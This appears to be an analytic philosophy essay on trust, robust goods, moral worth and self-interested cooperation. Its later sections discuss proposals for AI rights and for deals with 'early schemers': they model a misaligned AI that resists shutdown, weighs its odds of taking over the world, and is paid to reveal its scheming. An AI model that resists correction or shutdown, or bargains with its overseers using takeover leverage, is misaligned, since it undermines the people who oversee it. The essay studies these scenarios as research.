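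In a review of *The Robust Demands of the Good*, Paul Hurley points out that wanting security gives us a reason to want good dispositions in other people, but not obviously a reason to acquire them ourselves. A skilled liar might do better by only seeming faithful, a problem Gauthier also faced. Pettit can answer as a consequentialist, someone who thinks the right act is the one that best promotes the good from an impartial point of view. He can say that Ruth has reason to become more faithful because fidelity is good for her partner, whether or not it is good for her. This will not persuade a cheat who cares only about her own advantage, but Pettit is not trying to appeal to her self-interest.

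### Trust, reliance and assurance

Philosophers who write about trust draw a related distinction between trusting people and merely relying on them. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), holds that to trust someone is to rely on her good will toward you. We can also rely on people's habits, fears or greed without trusting them. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept late one day they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Similarly, a partner who knows that Ines ships sound goods only while they are profitable is relying on her self-interest. When she cheats him, he has predicted her behaviour wrongly, but she has not betrayed him, as Ruth would have by doing the same.

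Russell Hardin thinks that trust can rest on self-interest. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he says that I trust you because I think you have your own reasons to take my interests seriously, usually that you want our relationship to continue. He calls this "encapsulated interest", since your interests then include some of mine. This fits Clara, who expects a long relationship and looks after her partner to keep it going. On Hardin's account, her partner can trust her until she learns that he is about to retire.

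The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives a counterexample to Hardin's account. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around so that he can daydream about having sex with them. He takes care of most of their interests because he values the relationship, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Hardin seems to have described what makes people reliable, which is useful to know about a stranger, but to have left out the attitude whose absence would make the women feel wronged.

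The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi calls it trust when we expect someone to treat us well because of her character and intentions, and assurance when we expect it because of the incentives she faces. He imagines a person with a device in her throat that would force a thousand needles down it if she ever broke a promise. Anyone who knew about the device could count on her promises, however wicked she was, but would have assurance and not trust. Most of what Hardin calls trust is assurance in this sense.

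In ordinary dealings, people often rely on both commitment and incentives, and find it hard to tell how much they rely on each. Baier says she trusts her plumber to do a non-subversive job. An article in The Hedgehog Review (2001) replies that this is not quite true, since she knows she can complain about him, refuse to hire him again and warn her neighbours. Removing these safeguards would show how much she trusts him, but also expose her to the risk they guard against. A partner who opens every crate before the carrier leaves is in the same position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beyond some point, the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust that person.

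Trust can also create incentives. Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, argues that openly relying on someone can give her a further motive to prove reliable, because people want others to think well of them. A trader who kept his word only for this reason would lose that motive when nobody could find out. In her Tanner Lectures, Baier says that believing in other people's good will is good in itself, not merely because of the help it leads us to expect. A buyer who learned that his supplier had been honest only to win esteem would lose that good, even if every delivery had been sound.

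Trust in Baier's sense still requires less robustness than friendship in Pettit's. Baier says we may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poison out of the food, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least as long as this does not reduce his profits. The shopkeeper's good will may be real but may not survive much temptation, so knowing someone's motive does not tell you how far you can rely on it.

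### Whether robust care is love

Critics have made this point against Pettit's account of love as robust care. Suppose a man looks after his rich wife whether she is sick or well, but only because of her money, and would lose all interest in her if she went bankrupt. Bankruptcy would then destroy his disposition to care for her. Pettit's range excludes circumstances in which the disposition is gone, so the man seems to pass the test in every circumstance that remains, and his care counts as love. He would have failed if bankruptcy had only weakened his attachment until he stopped helping, so the more fickle husband does better on this test. Ines could pass in the same way if we said that the price rise destroyed her disposition to ship sound goods.

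Pettit replies that a gold-digger is still disposed to live off rich people when the money runs out, though his wife is no longer rich. Similarly, Ines was always disposed to ship sound goods as long as this was profitable, and she still has that disposition when she ships spoiled ones. This is a good reply, but it depends on what the husband and Ines treated as a reason. The critics conclude that people's reasons distinguish lovers from gold-diggers, and that robustness adds nothing.

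Pettit can answer that the reasons explain the robustness. Someone who helps you because you need help will tend to help whenever you need it, while someone who helps for money will stop when the money runs out. But a person's help could be robust without a friend's reasons behind it. Hurley imagines someone permanently conditioning a stranger, by a procedure like the one in *A Clockwork Orange*, to favour him even more reliably than his friends do. He might value this, but he would not think he had gained a friend. Pettit holds that friendship requires acting for the reasons that matter to a friend, such as the other person's needs, so he could say that the conditioning bypasses those reasons. But then the stranger's reasons would again decide whether this is friendship.

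The critics also argue that care is not necessary for love. A prisoner may love his daughter for years without being able to do anything for her, but Pettit holds that giving love requires providing some actual care. Pettit can say that he is describing what it takes to give someone love on a particular occasion, not what it takes to love them. The critics reply that a single loving act does not need to be robust. If the prisoner is released and cooks his daughter a meal because she is hungry, he does it out of love, even if he would have gone for a drink with an old friend instead, given the chance. They think robustness matters to whether he loves her, since we would doubt that he did if he often let a drink keep him away.

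### Robust goods in a consequentialist theory

Other objections concern how Pettit uses these goods in his moral theory. Vuko Andrić, in *Consequentialism and Robust Goods* (2019), argues that the theory fails because it implies very implausible value judgements. Pettit counts robustness as one of an act's consequences, to be weighed with the others, and in some cases this looks wrong. Suppose a flood threatens Ruth's partner's warehouse. Ruth could save ten crates out of friendship, or step aside for an opportunist with a bigger cart who would save eleven. If the friendship in Ruth's act is worth more than one crate, Pettit's theory implies that it is better for her to do the rescuing. Her partner might reasonably prefer the extra crate, and the case is more troubling if we replace the crates with people.

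Pettit could reply that Ruth would also show friendship by stepping aside, because a friend cares about what her partner needs and not about being the one to provide it. He also thinks some goods are too different to rank on one scale. The first reply answers the flood case, since Ruth gives her partner friendship whether or not she steps aside. But it does not settle choices between acts by different people. An official who had to send either a victim's friend or a slightly more effective stranger would still have to decide how many lives, if any, the friendship was worth.

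Pettit's consequentialism also limits how robust Ruth's honesty should be. If she asked each month whether honesty would do the most good, she would not be giving her partner her fidelity. Pettit therefore advises people to let their dispositions guide them but to stay ready to reconsider if a warning sign appears, such as a friend asking for help to move a body rather than to move an apartment. Hurley asks what Ruth should do if telling one lie would make many other people more honest. If she would lie whenever this did more good, she does not seem to have the disposition that her partner values. Pettit answers that lies and disrespect may change how other people act but are unlikely to give them honest or respectful dispositions. This makes such cases rare but still possible, so a consequentialist Ruth who would resist any temptation to cheat for profit might still cheat her partner for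 the public good.

### Moral worth and accidents

The critics' claim that a single loving act need not be robust has a close parallel in the debate about moral worth. Barbara Herman, in *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981), asks why Kant gave no moral credit to people who help others out of sympathy. She imagines a sympathetic person who sees a man struggling late at night with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum and helps him carry it, though the man may be stealing it. Sympathy responds to the man's struggle and not to whether helping him is right, so it leads to a right act only by luck. Herman concludes that a right act has moral worth only if it is no accident that the agent did what was right. She thinks the motive of duty meets this condition, because it moves people to act only when they think the act is right.

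Herman does not require a good motive to be so robust that it would prevail in every circumstance. Kant's shopkeeper is lucky that his interests coincide with honesty, and Herman denies that his honest action has moral worth. A trader who is honest from duty may also be lucky, in that nobody has offered her enough to cheat, but Herman does not deny her action moral worth for that reason.

Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits think that an agent can earn this credit without acting from duty. Arpaly's best-known example, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in. Huck helps because he has come to see Jim as a fellow human being. Arpaly thinks he deserves credit because Jim's humanity is what makes helping him right. Markovits, in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), holds that an act has moral worth when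 the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. She describes a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life to save strangers but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed him. She thinks he still deserves credit for the rescue, since he did act to save the strangers.

Arpaly gives counterfactuals a smaller role. She thinks people deserve more praise the more deeply they care about what matters morally, and someone who would go on helping others through a severe depression probably cares more than someone who helps only when life is easy. On this view, robustness is imperfect evidence of deep concern, because a devoted friend might fail you due to a phobia, while a lukewarm friend might never fail you only because she has nothing better to do.

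Other philosophers think that Huck's kind of motive still leaves too much to luck. Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016) that the agent must want to do what is right and know that her act is right. Zoë Johnson King argues in *Accidentally Doing the Right Thing* (2020) that people who respond to what makes an act right, without realising that it does so, still do the right thing by accident. She thinks credit belongs to people who do right deliberately, which excludes Huck because he believes he is doing wrong. Jessica Isserow argues in *Moral Worth* (2020) that an agent can earn credit whether she is moved by the rightness of an act or by whatever makes it right. These philosophers disagree about which motive connects an agent to the rightness of her act, not about how much temptation the motive could withstand.

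### Four traders

We can separate motive from robustness by comparing four traders who all ship sound goods at the original price, with δ at 0.55. Ruth ships because her partner is relying on her promise, and would do so even if cheating were worth 10 points. Nadia ships for the same reason and doesn't calculate her gains while the price is steady, but she would cheat if cheating were worth more than 3.3 points. Victor, a gangster, ships to a fellow member of the gang that controls the harbour. He would do so however much he could gain by cheating, because he wants the gang to keep its hold over the other traders. Ines ships because she gains more that way than by cheating, and would cheat if cheating were worth more than about 3.22 points.

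| Trader | Motive and robustness | Moral worth of the shipment (Herman, Markovits) | Disposition that Gauthier recommends | What the partner receives (Pettit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | good, robust | yes | yes | the crate and her fidelity |
| Nadia | good, fragile | yes | no | the crate and very little security |
| Victor | bad, robust | no | yes, if the gang's terms are fair | the crate and security while he stays in the gang |
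| Ines | self-interested, fragile | no | no | the crate |

A reductionist such as Binmore would give no one moral credit and would ask only which incentives could change each trader's conduct. By that measure, Nadia and Ines are almost the same. Sliwa and Johnson King would give Nadia credit only if she also saw that keeping her promise was right.

Nadia is the hardest case for Pettit. At 3.25 points she would ship sound goods and Ines would not, which is some evidence that the promise motivates her. If she gave in at the same price as Ines, we might suspect that she had been calculating all along. But as long as the promise is her reason, it is harsh to deny that she acted faithfully this month just because she would have given in at a higher price. More plausibly, she deserves credit for this crate, but her partner would be unwise to count on the next one. Herman and Markovits are right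 about the credit, and Pettit explains what Nadia's partner is missing.

Victor's case shows that robustness is not valuable in itself. Greed would not make him betray his partner, but his real aim would lead him to drop his partner for leaving the gang. If Victor instead cared about his partner for his partner's own sake, Pettit would have reason to say that Victor gives him friendship, but not that Victor should do whatever his friend asks. Victor would help his friend move a body, and his loyalty would be worse for surviving a request that should have ended it. Baier makes a similar point about trust, which helps conspirators as much as honest people, so destroying it can be right. Traders outside the gang would be safer if Victor were more like Ines, because they could then pay him to change sides.

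## Whether interest-based cooperation survives a shift in power

When Ines found other customers, her partner's threat to stop trading became weaker. John Rawls worried that something similar could happen to a whole society whose members keep the peace only because none of them can do better by breaking it. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he calls this kind of peace a modus vivendi. Such a society may treat its minorities well for generations, just as Ines shipped sound goods for years, without anyone knowing what would happen if one group became much stronger.

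### Rawls on toleration

Rawls's example is Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where neither side could defeat the other, they might agree to tolerate each other, but each would have stopped once it became dominant. In *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation*, Young explains that the parties to such an agreement have tried and failed to impose their views, and settle for the best they can get for the time being. Rawls compares the parties to two hostile states that sign a treaty but are ready to break it if conditions change.

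He contrasts this with an overlapping consensus, in which people who disagree about religion and philosophy support the same political principles, each for moral reasons drawn from their own outlook. A Catholic might support freedom of worship because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because he thinks people should run their own lives. Neither reason depends on how many Catholics or atheists there are. Rawls therefore expects both to keep supporting freedom of worship even if their own side comes to dominate.

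A society like this has what Rawls calls stability for the right reasons. Its citizens obey just laws because they want to act justly, whatever the penalties or the current balance of power. *In Search of a Stable Consensus* (Hédoin 2023) explains why this is hard to achieve. People may be tempted to benefit from just institutions without doing their share, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A sense of justice can overcome that temptation, but people who have one may still refuse to act justly if they expect others to cheat. They are then in an assurance game, as Ruth was once her dislike of cheating outweighed the gain from it.

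Citizens therefore need evidence of one another's sense of justice. Rawls thinks they provide it by defending laws in public with reasons that people of other outlooks could accept. Critics whom Hédoin discusses reply that people can easily offer such reasons without meaning them. A sixteenth-century Protestant who was waiting for his chance to suppress Catholics could have praised toleration as warmly as one who believed in it. His neighbours could not have told the two apart until Protestants became dominant, just as an observer could not have told Ines from Ruth before the price rise.

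Young raises a different doubt. A believer who supports toleration for moral reasons may care even more about saving souls. If her church gains power, she may decide that it is right to impose its teaching and stop supporting toleration, just as a cynic would once toleration no longer benefited him. Rawls admits that this could happen but thinks it unlikely. Young concludes that an overlapping consensus can't provide the stability Rawls wants. He is right that stability isn't guaranteed, but an overlapping consensus may still be more stable than a modus vivendi, because the believer, unlike the cynic, must conclude that her faith requires persecution before she will take an opportunity to persecute.

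Rawls also thinks a modus vivendi can grow into an overlapping consensus. People who first accept a constitution as a truce may become attached to it if it works well for long enough, because they get used to compromise and learn to trust opponents who keep to its terms. A peace that began from self-interest could then last, as long as moral support for it developed before the balance of power shifted too far.

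### How self-interested citizens can keep the peace

Defenders of self-interested democracy think Rawls's comparison with a treaty is misleading. When two states sign a treaty, their relative power changes for reasons outside the agreement, whereas a democratic constitution itself transfers power from one party to another, and citizens take this into account when they accept it. The defenders rely on models of self-enforcing democracy by political scientists such as Adam Przeworski and Barry Weingast, in which people obey the constitution purely because it serves their long-term interests. In these models, a party that loses an election accepts the result because it expects to win later, and the winner holds the next election because cancelling it would be too risky.

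Suppose that holding office is worth 1 to a party for each term, and that δ, the chance after each term that another follows, is 0.8. A party that has just lost gets nothing this term and has a 0.4 chance of winning each later term. If it accepts defeat, it can expect

0.4 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

The party could instead fight, which lowers its payoff by 1 and gives it a chance q of winning office for good. Permanent office is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so fighting is worth 5q − 1. This is more than the 1.6 from not fighting once q passes 0.52. The table shows what happens if the party wins over part of the army and q rises.

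| Chance of winning a fight (q) | Chance of winning each later election | Value of accepting defeat | Value of fighting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | peace |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | fight |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | peace |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | fight |

When q rises to 0.6, peace breaks down unless the party's electoral chances improve too. If those chances also rise to 0.6, the party does better by waiting for the next election than by fighting. Its opponent, which has just won, can still expect 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6 from obeying the constitution, compared with 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1 from fighting, so it has no reason to cancel elections.

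The defenders are right that an ordinary change of government need not threaten a self-interested peace. This is partly true by definition, since a constitution counts as self-enforcing only if both winners and losers gain by obeying it. They are also right that such a peace can survive a large shift in strength if the terms adjust. But Rawls is right that strength that grows outside the constitution can threaten it. If the party's electoral chances stay at 0.4, it has no self-interested reason for restraint once q reaches 0.6. The defenders themselves accept that unforeseen changes can destroy people's incentives to cooperate.

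There is also a moral objection to adjusting the terms. If the party wins more elections because more voters agree with it, nobody has a complaint. But if its opponents let it win more often because it has acquired an army, they are giving up political equality to keep the peace. Binmore would expect fair terms to shift towards the balance of power in this way, while Rawls would call the result unjust. Moral commitment could keep the peace without that concession. If the party's members counted breaking the constitution as a loss of 1, fighting would be worth it only when q passed 0.72, so their commitment would protect their opponents at 0.6 but not at 0.9.

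The chance of winning a fight also depends on how many people join in. Weingast argues that citizens have an interest in defending other people's rights, even against their own leaders, because people they abandon now will not help them later. Suppose some of the party's supporters would stay at home if it tried to seize power, lowering q from 0.6 to 0.4. Fighting would then be worth only 1, and the leaders would accept defeat. But staying at home does a supporter little good unless enough others do the same, so self-interested citizens need assurance about one another, just as Rawls's just citizens do.

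The defenders also borrow a distinction from the political theorist Danielle Allen. Rivalrous people pursue their interests without regard to how they affect others, while equitable people give high priority to preserving their relationships. Equitable citizens compromise and respect their opponents' rights, which Rawls thought self-interest could not reliably lead people to do. But equitable citizens who value their opponents only for the benefits of cooperating will stop compromising when they no longer need them. Those who value the relationship for its own sake already have some of the attachment that Rawls hoped would replace self-interest.

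### Rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply similar reasoning to people and AI systems. They consider future systems that are roughly as capable as people, can plan strategically, and are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people do not want. Under current law, such a system would be property, and its owner would gain by replacing or retraining it, because the owner would get no benefit from any effort it put into its own goals. The system would have reason to resist, since it could not achieve its goals after a shutdown. Governments would probably side with the owner.

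Salib and Goldstein treat humanity as one player and AI as the other. They count anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals as an attack, including shutting down a misaligned system.

| Payoffs (humans, AI) | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack even though both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real situation could have a different structure, but they want a solution that works in the hardest case.

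Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects humans to destroy it. A law against shutting it down would protect it but leave humans worse off, so the AI would doubt that they would keep obeying the law. There might also be too little to share. Suppose humans exploit the AI but treat it well enough that it obeys. The AI needs a payoff of more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to attacking, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. Together they need more than 4,000, so a total of 5,000 is enough. But if conflict were more damaging and an unopposed attack gained only 3,999, humans could not offer the AI enough and still prefer the arrangement.

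A peace contract between humans and AI would not solve the problem either, because if one side destroyed the other, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose ordinary contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could make either side pay if it broke the agreement. The AI would also need the right to own property, so that it could keep what it earned, and to sue people who harmed it. Corporations already have such rights. Owning property would also give the AI something to lose, so fines could deter it from other harmful conduct.

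In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But this is true only if the relationship is very likely to continue. For a given δ, the expected total is 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999 the total is 3,000, so attacking a peaceful partner is still more profitable. If each trade were worth 30, δ would only need to be above 0.994.

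Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that trades with an attacker gets nothing. Suppose each side thinks the other will either attack at once or trade for as long as the relationship lasts. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000, a side does better by trading when it thinks the chance that the other will trade is at least 50 per cent. If trade is worth 10,000, a chance of about 17 per cent is enough. Larger gains from trade therefore reduce how much the two sides need to trust each other.

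Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade has this effect among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But Salib and Goldstein also describe how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of rich merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism, even though this damaged Portugal's trade. They use the case to show that contracts are worth little to people whom others can attack freely. It also shows that some of a group's neighbours can gain more by robbing it than by trading with it, even when the group is very useful to the country.

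### Deals with AI systems

Other proposals could be carried out before AI systems gain legal rights. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) suggests paying misaligned systems to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. Its "early schemers" are systems that conspire against people but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over the world. The proposal, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, opens with a scenario set in March 2028. In it, an AI company has automated software engineering and is preparing a more capable model, but its safety team can't tell whether the current one is scheming.

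A scheming model in this position may have no good options, since it is too weak to win a fight and may soon be obsolete. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* explains that the company could offer it money or computing power to do its job in good faith or turn itself in. The company might then learn how to recognise scheming before it built something more dangerous.

How much an AI must be offered in a deal depends on what it wants. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking over all the world's resources and gets nothing if it fails. If its utility rises in proportion to the resources it controls, it will reject any offer of less than a tenth of them. One commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* points out that systems with diminishing returns would accept much less. If a thousandth of the resources gave an AI 90 per cent of the utility it could get from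 having them all, it would do better to accept that thousandth unless its chance of taking over was above 90 per cent.

The AI also has to believe it will receive its payment. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that people may struggle to make credible promises to AI systems, because they have so much control over the systems that they can easily deceive them. A developer could invent a generous offer just to see how a model responded. To make real offers more believable, developers could refrain from certain kinds of lie. An independent foundation or trust could also hold the payment, with legal recourse if its trustees betrayed their purpose. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends avoiding reliance on long-term promises where possible and favouring deals that both sides can complete soon and verify.

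### When one side no longer needs the other

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if people have nothing to offer. An AI would then do better to seize people's resources, and people would be left out, as anyone with nothing to offer is left out of a bargain for mutual advantage. Salib and Goldstein therefore limit the argument to moderately powerful AI systems, which can't be sure of winning a fight. They grant that a system that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people.

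Their main answer is that people may remain useful for longer than we expect, even after AI systems become better at every task. They imagine a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is better at taxes, but doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she gains $200 by hiring Betty. Economists say that Betty has a comparative advantage in doing taxes.

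An AI might hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine one whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If computer chips limit its work, it can gain by paying people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. If energy limits its work, hiring people is wasteful because they need energy too, so the AI would do the maintenance itself and take over the power supply. In this example, the AI's intelligence matters less than whether people use the resource it is short of.

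But comparative advantage shows only that Alice does better by hiring Betty than by doing her own taxes, not that she does better by hiring Betty than by robbing her. If Alice expects to need Betty for ten more years, their trade is worth $2,000 to her. If Betty has $10,000 in her office and no one would punish Alice for taking it, Alice gains more by robbing her. Similarly, people might still be useful to an AI, but less valuable to it than the land, power stations and chips they control. The AI would then keep the peace only if fighting was likely to fail or to bring heavy losses. In the election example, a party that was certain to win a fight would accept losing an election only if it was also certain to win every later one.

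Salib and Goldstein suggest other reasons why an AI might spare people. People might build a system that would destroy the resources an AI wanted if it took over, though this would deter the AI only until it could disable the system. They also suggest, as speculation, that an AI trained on human writing might come to prefer that people do certain tasks. Such a preference could protect people even if they were inefficient, but the protection would come from the AI's values rather than its need for trade.

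Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AI systems a right to self-improvement, unsupervised copying, or broad privacy. Rapid self-improvement or copying could upset the incentives for peace, and secrecy would make it harder for people to judge how strong the systems were. These limits make sense, but they also show how far the argument depends on the balance of power. If people expect the limits to fail, they have a reason to attack while they still can. This is the "Thucydides Trap", named after the Greek historian who thought Sparta's fear of growing Athenian power made war inevitable. Salib and Goldstein think the gains from trade avoid the trap, which they can do if both sides expect trade to go on indefinitely. But if people expect an AI to stop needing them after ten more trades, they can weigh only the gains from those ten against the danger of waiting.

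The proposals for deals already take account of this limit. *Making deals with early schemers* accepts that AI systems strong enough to take over would probably refuse to bargain, so it proposes deals with weaker ones. A deal with a weak system can help people prepare for a strong one, but it doesn't give the strong one any reason to cooperate. If an AI had promised to share resources with people after it no longer needed their cooperation, people would have to rely on its disposition to keep its word. Whether developers can train such a disposition is a separate question.

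People may also stop needing the AI. An early schemer that reveals its misalignment does so before it receives its full payment. Once its developers know how to detect systems like it, they may have nothing more to gain by paying. They might pay anyway to reassure later systems, but this incentive lasts only while they want those systems' help, and it works only if the systems can find out whether the developers paid. Deals that both sides complete quickly avoid much of this problem, and a trust can put the payment beyond the developers' reach. A promise to look after the AI's interests for decades is harder to secure, because people may later have the power to change the trust or the law that protects it. The promise's value to the AI then depends on whether people would keep it when doing so no longer benefited them.

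## What experiments on people show about calculated and principled cooperation

Suppose you ask two colleagues to proofread a paper. One agrees at once, while the other first asks how long it is. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) use this example in *Cooperate without looking* to show that people care how others decide to help as well as whether they do. They built a model to explain why, and other researchers have tested parts of it in games played for real money.

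### Cooperating without looking

In the model, one player receives a sealed envelope each round containing a note on how tempting it is to defect. She chooses whether to open it, then cooperates or defects. The other player sees both choices and decides whether to end the relationship. If he stays, another round follows with probability δ.

Suppose Ines's envelope holds a monthly price list. She and her partner each gain 1 point a round from cooperating, and δ is 0.8, so steady cooperation is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 points to each. In nine months out of ten, cheating would earn her 1 point more than cooperating, and in the tenth it would earn her 10 more. Her partner loses 20 points when a crate is spoiled.

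If Ines reads the list, she does better to ship sound goods when the extra gain from cheating is 1 point, because future trade is worth at least 4 points to her, but she does better to cheat when the extra gain is 10 points. If she acts on this, her partner can expect an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 points a round. He loses less by leaving as soon as he sees her open the envelope than by waiting for her to cheat.

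| What Ines does | Her expected total if her partner leaves only after a defection | Her expected total if he leaves anyone who looks |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Looks and always cooperates | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Looks and cheats only when the extra gain is 10 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| Always cheats | 2.9 | 2.9 |

If Ines's partner leaves anyone who looks, she does best to cooperate without opening the envelope. She misses out on the occasional 10 points but keeps her partner.

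In general, let a be the payoff from cooperating, c_l and c_h the payoffs from defecting when the temptation is low and high, and p the chance that it is low. Cooperating without looking can be an equilibrium when

a/(1 − δ) ≥ p·c_l + (1 − p)·c_h.

Here c_l is 2 and c_h is 11, because both include the 1 point Ines would have earned by cooperating. The condition is therefore 5 ≥ 2.9, which holds. Looking and still cooperating can be an equilibrium only when a/(1 − δ) ≥ c_h, which fails here because 5 is less than 11. The condition is stricter for a player who looks because the relationship must be worth at least as much as the largest temptation, rather than the average one. As in other repeated games, there is also an equilibrium in which one player always defects and the other always leaves.

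Not looking would still be worthwhile if the rare extra gain rose from 10 points to 31, but not if 10-point months came more often than one month in three. The policy therefore resembles Gauthier's constrained maximization, since it withstands a single temptation but depends on how common large temptations are. Hoffman and colleagues expect love to work the same way: a lasting improvement in someone's other prospects may end it, but a one-off temptation will not.

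The model also predicts when people won't mind a calculating partner. If Ines's partner lost 5 points instead of 20 from a spoiled crate, he would gain 0.4 points a round even if she looked and sometimes cheated. If she could gain at most 3 extra points by cheating, she would never cheat, so he could let her look.

Even if Ines leaves the envelope sealed, she would cheat if a clerk read out a 10-point price before she shipped, whereas Ruth knows what cheating would earn her and ships sound goods anyway. But a partner who can't see their motives would leave either of them for opening the envelope. A Kantian would see no reason to think less of Ruth for knowing what she gives up by keeping her promise. The model explains why we like partners who avoid temptation, but that is only part of why we might admire someone who resists it.

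### Whether the model debunks principle

The model explains uncalculating cooperation by its payoffs, but people need not cooperate for the sake of those payoffs. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread, as they might through learning or evolution. For each of 50 values of the payoff from cooperation, they started from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies. Some populations settled on defection and others on cooperation without looking. Someone raised in a population that cooperates without looking might feel that looking is wrong. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that "authentic altruism" is possible, because people who think only of the good they do for others attract enough trust to make up for what they sacrifice.

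They apply the same reasoning to Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. On their account, we dislike people who use others because they are likely to mistreat their partners once doing so benefits them. A Kantian can accept this account of where the dislike came from and still say that using people is wrong for another reason. Suppose Ruth's partner found, after her death, a diary showing that she had despised him and been honest only for profit. He would have no future dealings with her, but he might reasonably feel wronged. A reductionist could reply that he still feels a suspicion that was useful while she was alive, so the example does not refute the model.

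The model weakens one argument for principle. If people would admire uncalculating cooperators whether or not they deserved more moral credit, our admiration for Ruth is poor evidence that she deserves more. Prichard's argument that duty differs from profit doesn't rely on admiration, so the model doesn't affect it. The model gives some support to Pettit's view, because in it a partner who prefers people who don't look is right to think he is safer with them.

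This kind of explanation also covers loyalties that nobody should admire. In a more recent model, *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026), people contribute to a shared project to show that they will reciprocate trust later. The signal works regardless of how much good the contribution does, so a contribution that helps nobody, as with some displays of loyalty, could still persuade observers. Victor's gang would therefore have the same reason to prize his steadfastness as traders have to prize Ruth's, and a moral theory is needed to explain why hers is better.

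Hoffman and colleagues use their model to argue that bans on taboo trade-offs, such as the ban on euthanasia, are bad for society, because supporters gain a reputation for being trustworthy while the harm falls on everyone. But this would follow only if there were no other good reason for the ban, such as protecting patients from pressure to die. The model shows how people could benefit from supporting a ban, but not whether the ban is justified.

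### Whether people can recognise uncalculating cooperators

To reward people for not looking, a partner must be able to tell when they look. Hoffman and colleagues note that deliberation slows people's reactions, widens their pupils and raises their heart rate, and that the questions people ask can also reveal that they are looking. They cite an experiment in which subjects read about people who returned lost wallets and thought better of those who did so without hesitating. In other studies they describe, people took offence when a close friend repaid a kindness immediately, but not when a stranger did.

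Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea in two two-stage experiments. In the first stage, a subject decided whether to pay to help someone. One experiment let her choose whether to find out the exact cost before deciding, and the other measured how long she spent considering it. In the second stage, an observer could send her money, which the experimenters tripled, and the subject chose how much to return. Some subjects knew that the observer would learn how they had decided as well as what they chose.

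Subjects were more likely to help without checking the cost, and decided to help more quickly, when observers could see how they decided. Observers sent more money to uncalculating helpers, who gave more of it back. A subject who doesn't check the cost because someone is watching has calculated that she will benefit from seeming uncalculating, so her motive may be no better than that of Kant's shopkeeper. But the amounts returned are evidence of a real difference between people, because the game ended there and a subject who cared only about money would have kept everything.

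*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) repeated 26 online experiments, including one by Jordan and colleagues, with samples on average 3.5 times as large as the originals. It reproduced the original result in 14 of them. FORRT's database of replications lists the attempt at the experiment by Jordan and colleagues as a failure, in the entry *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. But Holzmeister and colleagues tested only one result from each paper, so the failure counts less against the other results that Jordan and colleagues reported.

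Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, ran a larger version with 1,306 pairs of people in each experiment. Subjects heard about a player who had entrusted 10 pence to another player and received nothing back. Each subject also had 10 pence and could spend some of it to give the victim 15 pence. Subjects knew that this would cost them between nothing and 10 pence, and they could choose to check the exact cost, which was 5 pence. Helpers who did not check were again more trustworthy than those who did, but the evidence that observers trusted them more was mixed.

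If uncalculating helpers are more trustworthy but observers don't trust them more, the difference in character is real but doesn't bring the reward that the model depends on. This would also weaken Gauthier's argument, which depends on people recognising constrained maximizers often enough to make constraint worthwhile.

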